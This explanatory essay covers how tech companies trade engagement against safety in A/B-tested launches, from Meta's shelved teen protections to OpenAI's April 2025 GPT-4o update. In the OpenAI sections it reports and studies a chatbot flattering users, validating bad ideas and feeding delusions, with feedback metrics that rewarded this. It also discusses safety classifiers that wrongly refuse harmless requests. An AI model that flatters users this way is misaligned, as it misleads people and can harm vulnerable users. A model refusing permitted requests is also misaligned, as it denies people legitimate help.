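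The opt-in reminder would therefore appear neither to reduce engagement nor to improve safety. The districts cite a document in which Meta predicted that it would have no effect on time spent on Instagram or on Instagram's revenue. Meta could have measured the reminder's effect on teenagers who asked for it by giving it to a random half of them, but the result might not apply to anyone else.

Making a feature optional also reduces both the engagement the company loses and the harm the feature prevents. If the teenagers who opt in are typical, the company loses as much engagement per unit of harm prevented as it would if the feature were on for everyone. The trade-off improves only if those who opt in benefit more than the rest would. That is plausible for teenagers who look for a way to hide like counts because they find them upsetting. It is less plausible for compulsive use, since the people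 who find it hardest to stop may also be the least likely to set a limit.

### Private accounts by default

Only approved followers can see posts from a private Instagram account. In autumn 2019, a Meta researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles, and almost all thought younger users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default and limiting tags, mentions and group messages from people they weren't connected to. The school districts, citing exhibits and depositions, trace the history of that proposal over five years.

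In March 2020, researchers returned to the idea of making teenagers' accounts private by default. They also considered a prompt that would encourage teenagers to choose a private account, which they thought carried "less risk to engagement metrics". Meta's growth team forecast that the company would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it adopted the default. In April the company told its well-being researchers that it would not create any new default settings of this kind. According to another internal estimate, the default would have eliminated 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages.

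The forecast counts people over a year, while the safety estimate counts interactions in a day. Over a year, 5.4 million interactions a day adds up to about 1.97 billion, or roughly 1,300 for each teenager the growth team expected to lose. If Meta lost another 1.5 million teenagers every year, the total would reach 7.5 million in the fifth year, and the ratio would fall to about 260. Neither ratio settles whether Meta should have launched the default, because someone still has to decide how many unwanted messages must be prevented to justify losing one user, just as someone has to choose the weight *w* in a combined score.

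Both counts are also poor measures of harm to teenagers. An unwanted interaction could be spam or a sexual approach from an adult, and the 5.4 million figure doesn't separate them. The districts later multiply the figure by 365 and call the result unwanted interactions "between adults and minors", which is narrower than their first description. Meta has said that a different figure from 2020, of 500,000 inappropriate interactions with children a day, was based on overly broad criteria and included many harmless contacts. The 5.4 million may have a similar problem, although Meta's statement doesn't mention that figure. In the other count, a teenager who stops using Instagram is a loss to Meta, but the teenager may be better or worse off.

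In August 2020, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching the default. Only the growth team advised against launching it yet. It forecast that after five years Meta would have 2.2% fewer teenagers using its service each day. The estimate of the benefit covered a single day. Meta did not launch the default that year because, according to a later internal message, "the growth impact was too high".

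Two researchers also argued in April 2020 that stricter defaults would work against users' interests by stopping new users from forming good connections with people they didn't know. The districts allege that managers had already made the decision and asked the researchers for a story to justify it. The argument could still be correct for some teenagers, such as those who use Instagram to meet others who share an unusual hobby.

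Meta adopted part of the proposal in 2021. It asked new users under 16 to choose between a public and a private account, with "private" already selected. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that this was not a true default. Existing teenage users kept their settings. Meta also announced that it would stop adults from messaging teenagers who didn't follow them, but in February 2022 staff found that half of the message requests teenagers received still came from adults. One cause was that the block didn't cover users whose age Meta couldn't predict.

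One employee complained that the 2021 version had a terrible effect on teenagers' engagement and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", but the brief includes no test results to support this. If the complaint is accurate, the weaker version may have protected few teenagers, or Meta's metrics may have been unable to detect the protection. The complaint also makes it harder to assume that the full default would have prevented all 5.4 million interactions. Meta did not extend private accounts to all teenagers, including existing users, until the end of 2024.

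### Hidden like counts

Instagram did test hiding the number of likes on posts. Mosseri announced the project, known internally as Daisy, in 2019, and the company ran a series of tests in early 2020. Test results for both well-being and business metrics have been reported for Daisy, unlike for the proposals for break reminders and private accounts.

According to the documents quoted by the school districts, users with hidden like counts were significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves. They also compared likes less often, a statistically significant result for both teenagers and older users. Some of that drop is unsurprising because people can't easily compare numbers they can't see, so the result on how people felt is more useful, although the brief doesn't give its size. The change reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%.

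Mark Zuckerberg saw some benefit in Daisy, Instagram's project to hide like counts, but was "unconvinced" that a full rollout would be positive. An internal document said Instagram would need stronger evidence that Daisy was important than it had presented to him at a February review. Meta shelved the change, which another document called "pretty negative to FB metrics". In 2021 it released hidden like counts as an optional setting.

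This is the clearest of the teenage cases in which lost engagement and revenue counted against a measured safety benefit. The change was not stopped automatically, because an executive weighed the conflicting results. The drop in time spent was within the 0.5% margin used in the earlier break-reminder example, though a precise enough test would still have flagged it as a deterioration. Zuckerberg might reasonably have doubted that a small improvement in survey answers was worth 1% of revenue, but outsiders can't check that judgement without knowing the size of the improvement.

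The decision also discouraged the people who had worked on the project. One employee wrote that the bar for improvements in well-being was "too high to be achievable". Another doubted that the company could launch any broad change to improve well-being if it couldn't launch this one.

If 3.48% of young users turn the setting on and each responds as people did in the test, the average drop in time spent shrinks from 0.29% to about 0.01%, and the average benefit shrinks in the same proportion.

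### Time limits at TikTok and quiet hours at Snapchat

TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers was on by default from the start, but they could easily bypass it. In late 2022, when American and European politicians were criticising the app as addictive, TikTok's government relations team asked for a new screen-time feature quickly. The trust and safety team proposed a hard cap on teenagers' use. Government relations preferred a limit that teenagers could turn off, according to the school districts' brief. In the version TikTok launched in 2023, a teenager who reached 60 minutes could enter a four-digit code and keep using the app.

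The company meant its screen-time tools to change how people saw TikTok and thereby raise daily users and retention. It did not judge them by whether they reduced screen time. "Our goal is not to reduce time spent," an internal product document said. Another document described screen-time controls as a chance to make TikTok seem safer for teenagers. Managers also limited how much these projects could reduce use of the app. The limit worked like a non-inferiority margin, but the figure is redacted.

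In internal tests of these tools, TikTok found no "negative impact" on the length of minors' average session, the number of daily users or retention. This was a good result for the company because the tools had stayed within the limit, but to a parent who hoped they would reduce use, it would suggest that they had failed. However, none of the three metrics measures minutes per day. If sessions stayed the same length, a teenager who opened the app four times a day instead of five would use it a fifth less without changing any of the metrics. The public version of the brief does not give a figure for the 60-minute limit's effect on daily minutes.

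TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has stricter limits on Douyin, its Chinese app, where verified users under 14 have been limited to 40 minutes a day since 2021 and can't use the app between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Half the teenagers in TikTok's focus groups wanted tools that would stop them from ignoring a limit, but TikTok rejected a limit that users couldn't bypass. The districts attribute that decision to the limit's effect on viewing time and cite an executive's remark that even a few minutes less would mean fewer ads.

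Snap tested the removal of an existing protection, Snapchat's quiet hours between midnight and 7 a.m., when the app sent no push notifications. In an A/B test, removing quiet hours increased the number of daily users, and Snap scrapped the feature after staff described it as an obstacle to growth. The result would favor removal under a launch rule that used daily users as the success metric. The passage doesn't indicate that the test measured sleep, and the size of the gain is redacted. TikTok and Snap didn't immediately respond when Horwitz asked about the brief.

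### Blocked proposals and weak launches

Horwitz lists two separate allegations: that Meta blocked tests of safety features that might harm growth, and that it deliberately designed features for young people to be ineffective and rarely used. In several cases, a company held back a strong version of a protection and launched a weak one, so the same proposal can be an example of both.

| Protection | Stronger version | What stopped it | What users got instead |
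|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | On by default for younger teenagers | Forecast loss, no test | An optional setting in 2021 |
| Private accounts | Default for all teenagers | Forecast loss of teenage users | A preselected option for new users under 16 in 2021 |
| Hidden like counts | Hidden for everyone | Test results and an executive's doubts | An optional setting in 2021 |
| TikTok time limit | A cap users can't bypass | Expected loss of viewing time | A 60-minute limit with a bypass in 2023 |
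| Snapchat quiet hours | No notifications from midnight to 7 a.m. | A gain in daily users when removed | No scheduled quiet hours |

There is fairly good evidence, including testimony and documents written at the time, that companies blocked stronger versions of these protections. The evidence that Meta intended its features to fail is weaker. Béjar called Take a Break "designed to fail", and Meta projected that more than 99% of teenagers wouldn't use it. But a team that couldn't get approval to turn the reminder on by default might still have thought an optional one was better than nothing. Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed the allegations and said the company's safety measures for teenagers were effective.

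A count of launches doesn't show how many teenagers each feature reaches. Mosseri testified that there are "no silver bullets" and that Instagram has to do many things that add up. That strategy is sensible if each feature reaches many teenagers, but ten optional features that each reach 0.3% of teenagers can together reach at most 3%. A weak feature also doesn't appear in the company's records as a failed test, because it doesn't lower engagement enough to cross a guardrail threshold.

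### Teen Accounts and Meta's defence

Teen Accounts are Meta's strongest answer to the claim that it always puts engagement first. They are private, restrict messages from strangers and limit sensitive content, and Meta enrols all teenagers automatically. Meta says that making accounts private and letting parents limit time on Instagram could hurt engagement and growth, but that it did both because they were the right decisions. It also argues that leaving people unprotected is bad for business, since teenagers who encounter bullying or unwanted advances will leave for a competitor.

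The first argument is partly convincing. If the growth team's forecasts were even roughly right, Meta accepted a substantial loss when it made all teenagers' accounts private. But the argument doesn't explain why Meta waited until 2024. Company leaders may have changed their minds, or lawsuits and the threat of regulation may have made the old settings more expensive to keep. A Los Angeles jury has since found Meta and Google negligent in a separate case. The business argument fits poorly with the growth team's forecast that Meta would lose teenagers by protecting them.

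Because 97% of younger teenagers keep the restrictions, the default reaches far more people than the optional tools did. That figure doesn't measure how many unwanted messages the restrictions prevent or how much time teenagers spend on the app, and it can miss teenagers who registered as adults. Meta says it uses AI to find these teenagers and apply the restrictions. The time protection remains fairly weak. According to Novaknown, Teen Accounts show a notice after 60 minutes of use a day, but teenagers can dismiss it. A parent who sets up supervision can impose a limit that blocks the app.

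### A looser safety limit for teenagers

Even with stricter account settings, ordinary changes to the ranking algorithm can make a feed less safe. The school districts say that, under Meta's technical documentation, a ranking change could worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers but by only 0.1% for the general population. An expert witness for Meta agreed it was "intuitively plausible" to see this as less protective of teenagers than it should be.

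The reason may be statistical, as it is for the higher escalation threshold that Airbnb can set for small experiments. According to another document quoted in the brief, teenagers are 18% of daily users. If their results vary as much as everyone else's, a test that can rule out a 0.1% loss for all users can rule out only a loss of about 0.24% (0.1%/√0.18) for teenagers. Meta may have based both limits on what its tests could detect, although the match could be a coincidence.

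Such a rule protects the smallest groups least, however vulnerable they are. If 50 launches each used the full allowance, the measured harm would rise by about 13% for teenagers and 5% for the general population. To apply the same 0.1% limit to teenagers with equal confidence, Meta would need about 5.6 times as many of them in each test.

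## How AI assistants are tested on users before release

Companies that make AI assistants also test changes on a sample of users. A model update is harder to test than a new account setting because retraining can change how the model answers almost any question. The company therefore has to decide in advance which behaviours to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in its A/B test, but withdrew it within days because ChatGPT was flattering users so heavily.

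### OpenAI's checks before a launch

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Staff often tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into one candidate model and ran a series of checks on it.

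OpenAI used offline evaluations to score the candidate model's answers to stored questions about maths, coding and other subjects, and to rate its personality. Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

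A candidate that passed earlier checks then went to a small share of users in an A/B test. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people used ChatGPT. These metrics measure whether people liked an answer and came back. Users may like bad advice when they first receive it, so the metrics can't show whether the advice was good.

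### How flattery got into the April update

During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training process scores them and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose someone asks whether to quit a job and open a café. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total score is:

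score = main signal + *w* × thumbs signal

The candid answer scores higher when *w* is 0.3 (0.95 to 0.87), but the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is 0.6 (1.14 to 1.10). The order changes once *w* passes 0.5, so training can start to reward flattery even though the main signal still counts against it. If two adjustments each added 0.3 to *w*, either would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering answer score higher.

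These numbers are invented, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that Aidan McLaughlin, one of OpenAI's model designers, also blamed the standing instructions given to the model at launch.

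### Good results against testers' unease

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), four of them say that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day. The article doesn't report the size of either effect.

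| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ability, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users | HH was among the top-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and use | Users liked HH and came back more often |

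Accounts of the hands-on testing differ. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

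OpenAI then had to choose between good scores and what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers, and it launched HH because users had responded well. That wasn't obviously careless, since people who know the old version of a model well may find any new one strange, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers' doubts turn out to be justified. But no metric covered the problem, so only the testers could have caught it.

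Detecting a rise in sycophancy wouldn't have required a large test. Suppose 10% of the old model's answers to requests for advice were sycophantic, and the update raised this to 13%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for rare harms, a test could reliably detect the rise with about 1,800 graded answers per group.

The worst consequences would have been much harder to detect. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A test would need about 2.3 million users per group to reliably detect a 10% rise in that figure. OpenAI called its A/B test small, and it wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress at the time.

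Georgetown Law also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing that month. More time might have helped staff investigate the testers' doubts, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to run.

### The rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised them absurdly. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

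OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The March update that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG over earlier versions because it was better at maths, science and coding. Nobody has reported that engagement was the reason.

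The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't have caused all of these cases. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't prove that the model caused it.

### A harmful change that passed

Facebook counted a drop in sessions against a change that made the feed less objectionable, while OpenAI counted a rise in users returning daily in favour of a change that made the model worse for them. To prevent these mistakes, someone has to launch the change despite bad results in the first case and hold it back despite good results in the second.

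The launch rules described earlier wouldn't have prevented the second mistake. HH improved at least one success metric, and OpenAI had no guardrail metric for sycophancy. Spotify's platform would have recommended shipping a change with those results if it passed the other tests.

A metric that rises with something harmful can cause both mistakes. Removing the flattery after HH launched was a safety change. If users were more likely to return to HH, an A/B test of the rollback would probably have shown a drop in daily return, and a company that followed the metric would have kept HH. OpenAI judged from public complaints and early usage that it had to act. Less obvious flattery might not have provoked enough complaints to prompt a rollback.

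### Do people prefer models that flatter them?

OpenAI says in its post that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable answers. Several experiments have since tested how strongly people prefer such answers, and the results depend on what researchers compare a flattering model with.

The best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. People who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. But they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher.

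The comparison was extreme. The study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that the researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. So the experiment shows that people would rather return to a chatbot that takes their side than to one that condemns them, but not that they prefer flattery to balanced advice. The 13% also comes from answers to a survey question, not from records of people returning.

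In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to have short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order. Participants then picked the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

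The same researchers ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. People assigned the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people assigned the neutral version. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. An A/B test based on ratings of the chatbot would count the first two results as a success and would not measure the third.

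In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood over time, and that feeling grew faster than in the neutral group. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer test will expose flattery if people tire of it, but a three-week test might favour it as much as a short one does. However, the researchers scheduled the conversations, so the study doesn't show how often people would have returned by choice.

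*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), found a limit to people's preference for sycophancy. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. The standard chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was inclined to do. People found a more sycophantic version, with a gap of 59 points, less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Unlike the surveys, this last measure had real consequences, because a person's answer could determine which chatbot they got for a later decision.

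The results are compatible if people like some flattery but not too much. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with condemnation, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with neutrality, while Conlon and Schwardmann started with a flattering model and added more. The subject may also matter, since someone describing a quarrel probably wants sympathy more than someone choosing investments. People can also like flattery when they recognize it. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the Science study, told Stanford University (2026) that users know the models flatter them.

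Conlon and Schwardmann also found less harm than most researchers expected. They measured how far apart people with opposite inclinations ended up, compared with a group that had no chatbot. The standard model brought the two sides' choices closer by 0.22 standard deviations and made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would push the sides apart. The extra-sycophantic version removed most of this benefit, but it didn't leave the two sides significantly further apart than having no chatbot. So a sycophantic model can still improve many decisions, but that doesn't help a user whose delusion it encourages.

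### The promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality. It would act on indirect measures or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users volunteer to try new models early.

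This in effect overrides the launch metrics, but OpenAI didn't say how much sycophancy would be too much or who would decide. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

There is good evidence that OpenAI began to measure sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages, the main version of GPT-5 did nearly three times better than GPT-4o on sycophancy. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The A/B result matters more here because OpenAI had said that its A/B tests in April lacked a good signal for sycophancy.

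Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it warmer. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the announcement, which promised touches like "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI had apparently checked the change against a safety metric, as it had said it would. But the result depends on whether the test counts "Good question" as flattery, and OpenAI had decided that the phrase wasn't flattery.

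In October 2025 OpenAI added tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that unwanted responses in sensitive conversations fell by 65% to 80%.

OpenAI has continued to publish safety scores in 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* compares successive versions of ChatGPT's models on deliberately difficult prompts, including two monthly updates to GPT-5.5 Instant. Such comparisons can catch a small update that makes behaviour worse, as one did in April 2025. The scores don't always improve. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz saw no improvement on OpenAI's measures for mental health or self-harm.

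OpenAI promised to block bad launches, not to make each model better than the last, so a lack of improvement doesn't break the promise. It doesn't show that OpenAI kept the promise either. To confirm that, outsiders would need to know which scores would have stopped a release, or see an update that did well with users but was withheld by OpenAI because of its behaviour.

Users' preferences still affect ChatGPT after a launch. GPT-5 came with a router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company continuously trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. Correctness should limit the influence of the other two signals, at least for questions that have a correct answer, but a request for advice about a quarrel usually doesn't have one.

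### Engagement after the rollback

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to count how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial because staff were used to judging their work by how impressive its demos were. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

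OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that it looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is reasonable for a tool that helps with work, but OpenAI had also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness might cause heavy use rather than result from it, but either way, a company can't assume that more use means people are doing better.

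In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again because the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could choose a friendlier personality.

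The goal put pressure on safety work, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that OpenAI weakened or rejected a particular safety change to meet it. A team can also attract users with a faster or more capable model. The risk is that making a model warmer and more flattering may be among the easiest ways to meet the 5% goal, as the April test suggested.

OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o despite protests. Users had already saved it from retirement once, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune. When OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the new date, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day. Retiring it therefore risked little engagement, though it angered some devoted users.

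In September 2025 OpenAI announced a deal to buy Statsig, whose software it already used for many of its tests. Statsig's platform runs A/B tests and lets developers switch features on or off for chosen groups of users. The price was $1.1 billion, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig*. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) says the platform had already "played a central role" in how OpenAI launched products, and that Statsig would keep serving other customers.

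Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, who had spent a decade at Meta, took charge of engineering for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, including the systems for integrity work. OpenAI's purchase of Statsig shows that the company expected to run more experiments, faster, but not what it measures, since the same platform can test for sycophancy as easily as for whether users return daily.

### Sycophancy at other companies

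OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before the GPT-4o update, so the problem was well known in the industry. In 2026 Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of real conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, according to a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The rate was 25% when the subject was relationships and 38% when it was spirituality. A launch test that measured only the average could miss a large increase in one of these subjects, just as an average for all Instagram users can hide an effect on teenagers.

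Models from other companies flatter users too. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including some from Google and Meta, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Competition for users had therefore not made models steadily more flattering, perhaps because people don't want flattering models or because companies had started to test for flattery.

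People use companion chatbots as friends or partners, so attachment is part of the product. Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, used an OpenAI model in 2020. Some of OpenAI's researchers worried about users who said they depended on their companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts, while other staff thought adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Staff had settled the question by arguing in memos and Slack messages. An A/B test measuring how many users return each day would have been of little use, because dependent users return every day.

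### What a safeguard itself must pass

Companies also add safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. A safeguard that refuses too many harmless requests annoys users, a slow one makes them wait, and one that needs a lot of computing power makes every answer more expensive. Safeguards therefore have to stay within limits on all three, and each limit works like a guardrail metric with a margin.

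In early 2025, Anthropic published results for classifiers that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with making weapons capable of mass harm. Testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past a prototype, and none found a method that worked on every question. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to run. A revised version raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

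If the refusal rate for harmless requests rises by 0.38 percentage points, 3,800 more requests in every million are refused. If there were also ten dangerous requests and the classifiers caught them all, more than 99% of the extra refusals would be mistakes. An A/B test would register the mistaken refusals as lower ratings or reduced use, but it couldn't count the attacks that the classifiers prevented. Companies therefore have to measure that benefit separately, by asking testers to attack the system, and then decide whether it justifies the mistaken refusals.

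The extra computing also limits how many people a company can serve. If each answer needs 23.7% more computing, the same machines can handle about 19% fewer answers. Delay depends on how the safeguard works. A classifier that checks the whole answer before the user sees it makes the user wait, while one that checks the text as the model writes it is faster but may stop an answer halfway through.

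A company can cut these costs by running a cheap check on every request and a better, more expensive one only on requests that the first check flags as suspicious. If the cheap check adds 1% to the cost of every request, and the expensive check adds 25% to the cost of the 5% that are flagged, the total cost rises by 2.25%. But a dangerous request that the cheap check misses never reaches the expensive one, so the company has to test the two together.

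## Metrics that can detect harm or long-term value

Anthropic could measure how well its classifiers worked by asking testers to attack them. A social platform has no such test for bullying or for videos that worsen an eating disorder, so it has to look for changes in harm among its users. Ofcom sorts metrics by how directly they measure harm. Process metrics measure the company's own work, such as how quickly moderators review reports. Risk metrics measure how often users come across harmful material or behaviour, and harm metrics measure how it affects them.

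Process metrics are the easiest to collect and the least informative. If a company hides its reporting form, moderators will have fewer reports to review and will probably get through them faster, but users will be no safer. Harm metrics are the most informative, but serious harms are rare and often happen where the company can't observe them. Most of the metrics that could change a launch decision therefore measure risk or are based on users' answers about what happened to them.

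### Prevalence

Prevalence is usually the share of views going to content that breaks the platform's rules. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the goals platforms set for a team or the whole company. A launch rule can use prevalence as the success metric for a demotion or as a guardrail for every other change.

Because prevalence is a ratio, it can fall while harm stays the same. Suppose a user sees 1,000 posts a week, two of them hateful, so prevalence is 0.2%. If a new feature adds 250 harmless posts, prevalence falls to 0.16%, but the user still sees both hateful posts. The ratio can also exaggerate an increase. In a 2020 experiment on Facebook, a nearly chronological feed raised the share of views going to "untrustworthy" content by 70%, while time spent fell by 20%. If views fell in line with time, users saw only about 36% more of this content. Reporting a count per user beside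 the share would prevent both mistakes.

Prevalence also depends on accurate labels. If a company uses the same classifier to demote posts and to count violations, measured prevalence will fall after the demotion even if the classifier is often wrong. Violating posts that the classifier misses stay in the feed but aren't counted. The company can avoid this by having people label a random sample of views without seeing the classifier's labels. But those people will still apply the platform's rules, so they won't count posts that fall just short of a violation, and they may count a mild insult the same as a credible threat.

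### The most exposed users

An average doesn't show how unevenly harmful material is spread across users. Suppose 95 of 100 users see one harmful video a week and the other five see 100 each. One change removes the single video from the 95 users' feeds, which cuts average exposure by 16%. Another reduces the five heavy viewers' exposure from 100 videos each to 80, which cuts the average by 17%. The two changes would score nearly the same under a launch rule based on the average, although only the second helps the people at greatest risk.

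Analysts can instead measure exposure to harmful content among the most exposed users. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommendations that aimed to reduce how much "unhealthy" content the top 5% of users viewed. Analysts should choose this group by what people saw before the test. If they pick people during an unusually bad week, exposure will tend to fall the following week even if the company changes nothing.

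Analyzing a smaller group of users can make a test more powerful if the effect is concentrated in that group. For example, exposure might fall by 1% on average because it falls by 10% for a tenth of users and doesn't change for the rest. Other things being equal, detecting a 10% effect takes about a hundredth as many people as detecting a 1% effect. Since only a tenth of users are in the group, the test could be about a tenth as large. The workshop participants disagreed about how often effects are concentrated like this. Several often saw large differences between groups, while others found that most ranking changes had similar proportional effects on everyone.

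Exposure counts also don't account for differences in how vulnerable viewers are. A diet video is harmless to most people but may harm someone with an eating disorder. To protect that person, the company would need to know who is vulnerable, and many users would not want it to have such sensitive information.

### Surveys of bad experiences

Asking users can reveal harms that a classifier misses. A comment such as "nice photo" is harmless from a friend but may be frightening from a former partner whom the user has blocked twice. Meta ran a continuing survey called TRIPS (Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey) that asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation, impersonation or other problems in the previous seven days.

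Surveys can also measure how bad an experience was. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram compared users who had its recent product changes with a holdout group that didn't. The changes had not reduced how many people reported bullying, but had reduced how severe they said it was. Under a launch rule based only on yes-or-no answers, the changes would have shown no benefit.

The main obstacle is the number of survey answers needed. If 5% of users report bullying, a test needs about 30,000 answers per group to reliably detect a 10% fall. If only 2% of people answer the survey, the company must send it to about 1.5 million users per group. That is possible for Instagram, but not for most services.

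People who have left the platform don't answer surveys, which can reverse the result of a test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 control users are harassed and half of them quit. The survey then finds harassment among 50 of the remaining 950 users, or 5.3%. In a treatment group of the same size, a safety change reduces the number of victims to 80 and all of them stay, so the survey finds a higher rate, 8%, even though fewer people were harassed. Analysts can partly correct for this by also counting the people who left each group.

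Broader questions are even less useful for a single launch. Facebook staff found that measures such as whether the company "cares about you" were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Large changes to ranking typically move well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400 answers per group. If an ordinary product change had a tenth of that effect, detecting it would take about 640,000. Stray and colleagues found no effect on participants' well-being even after months with altered feeds.

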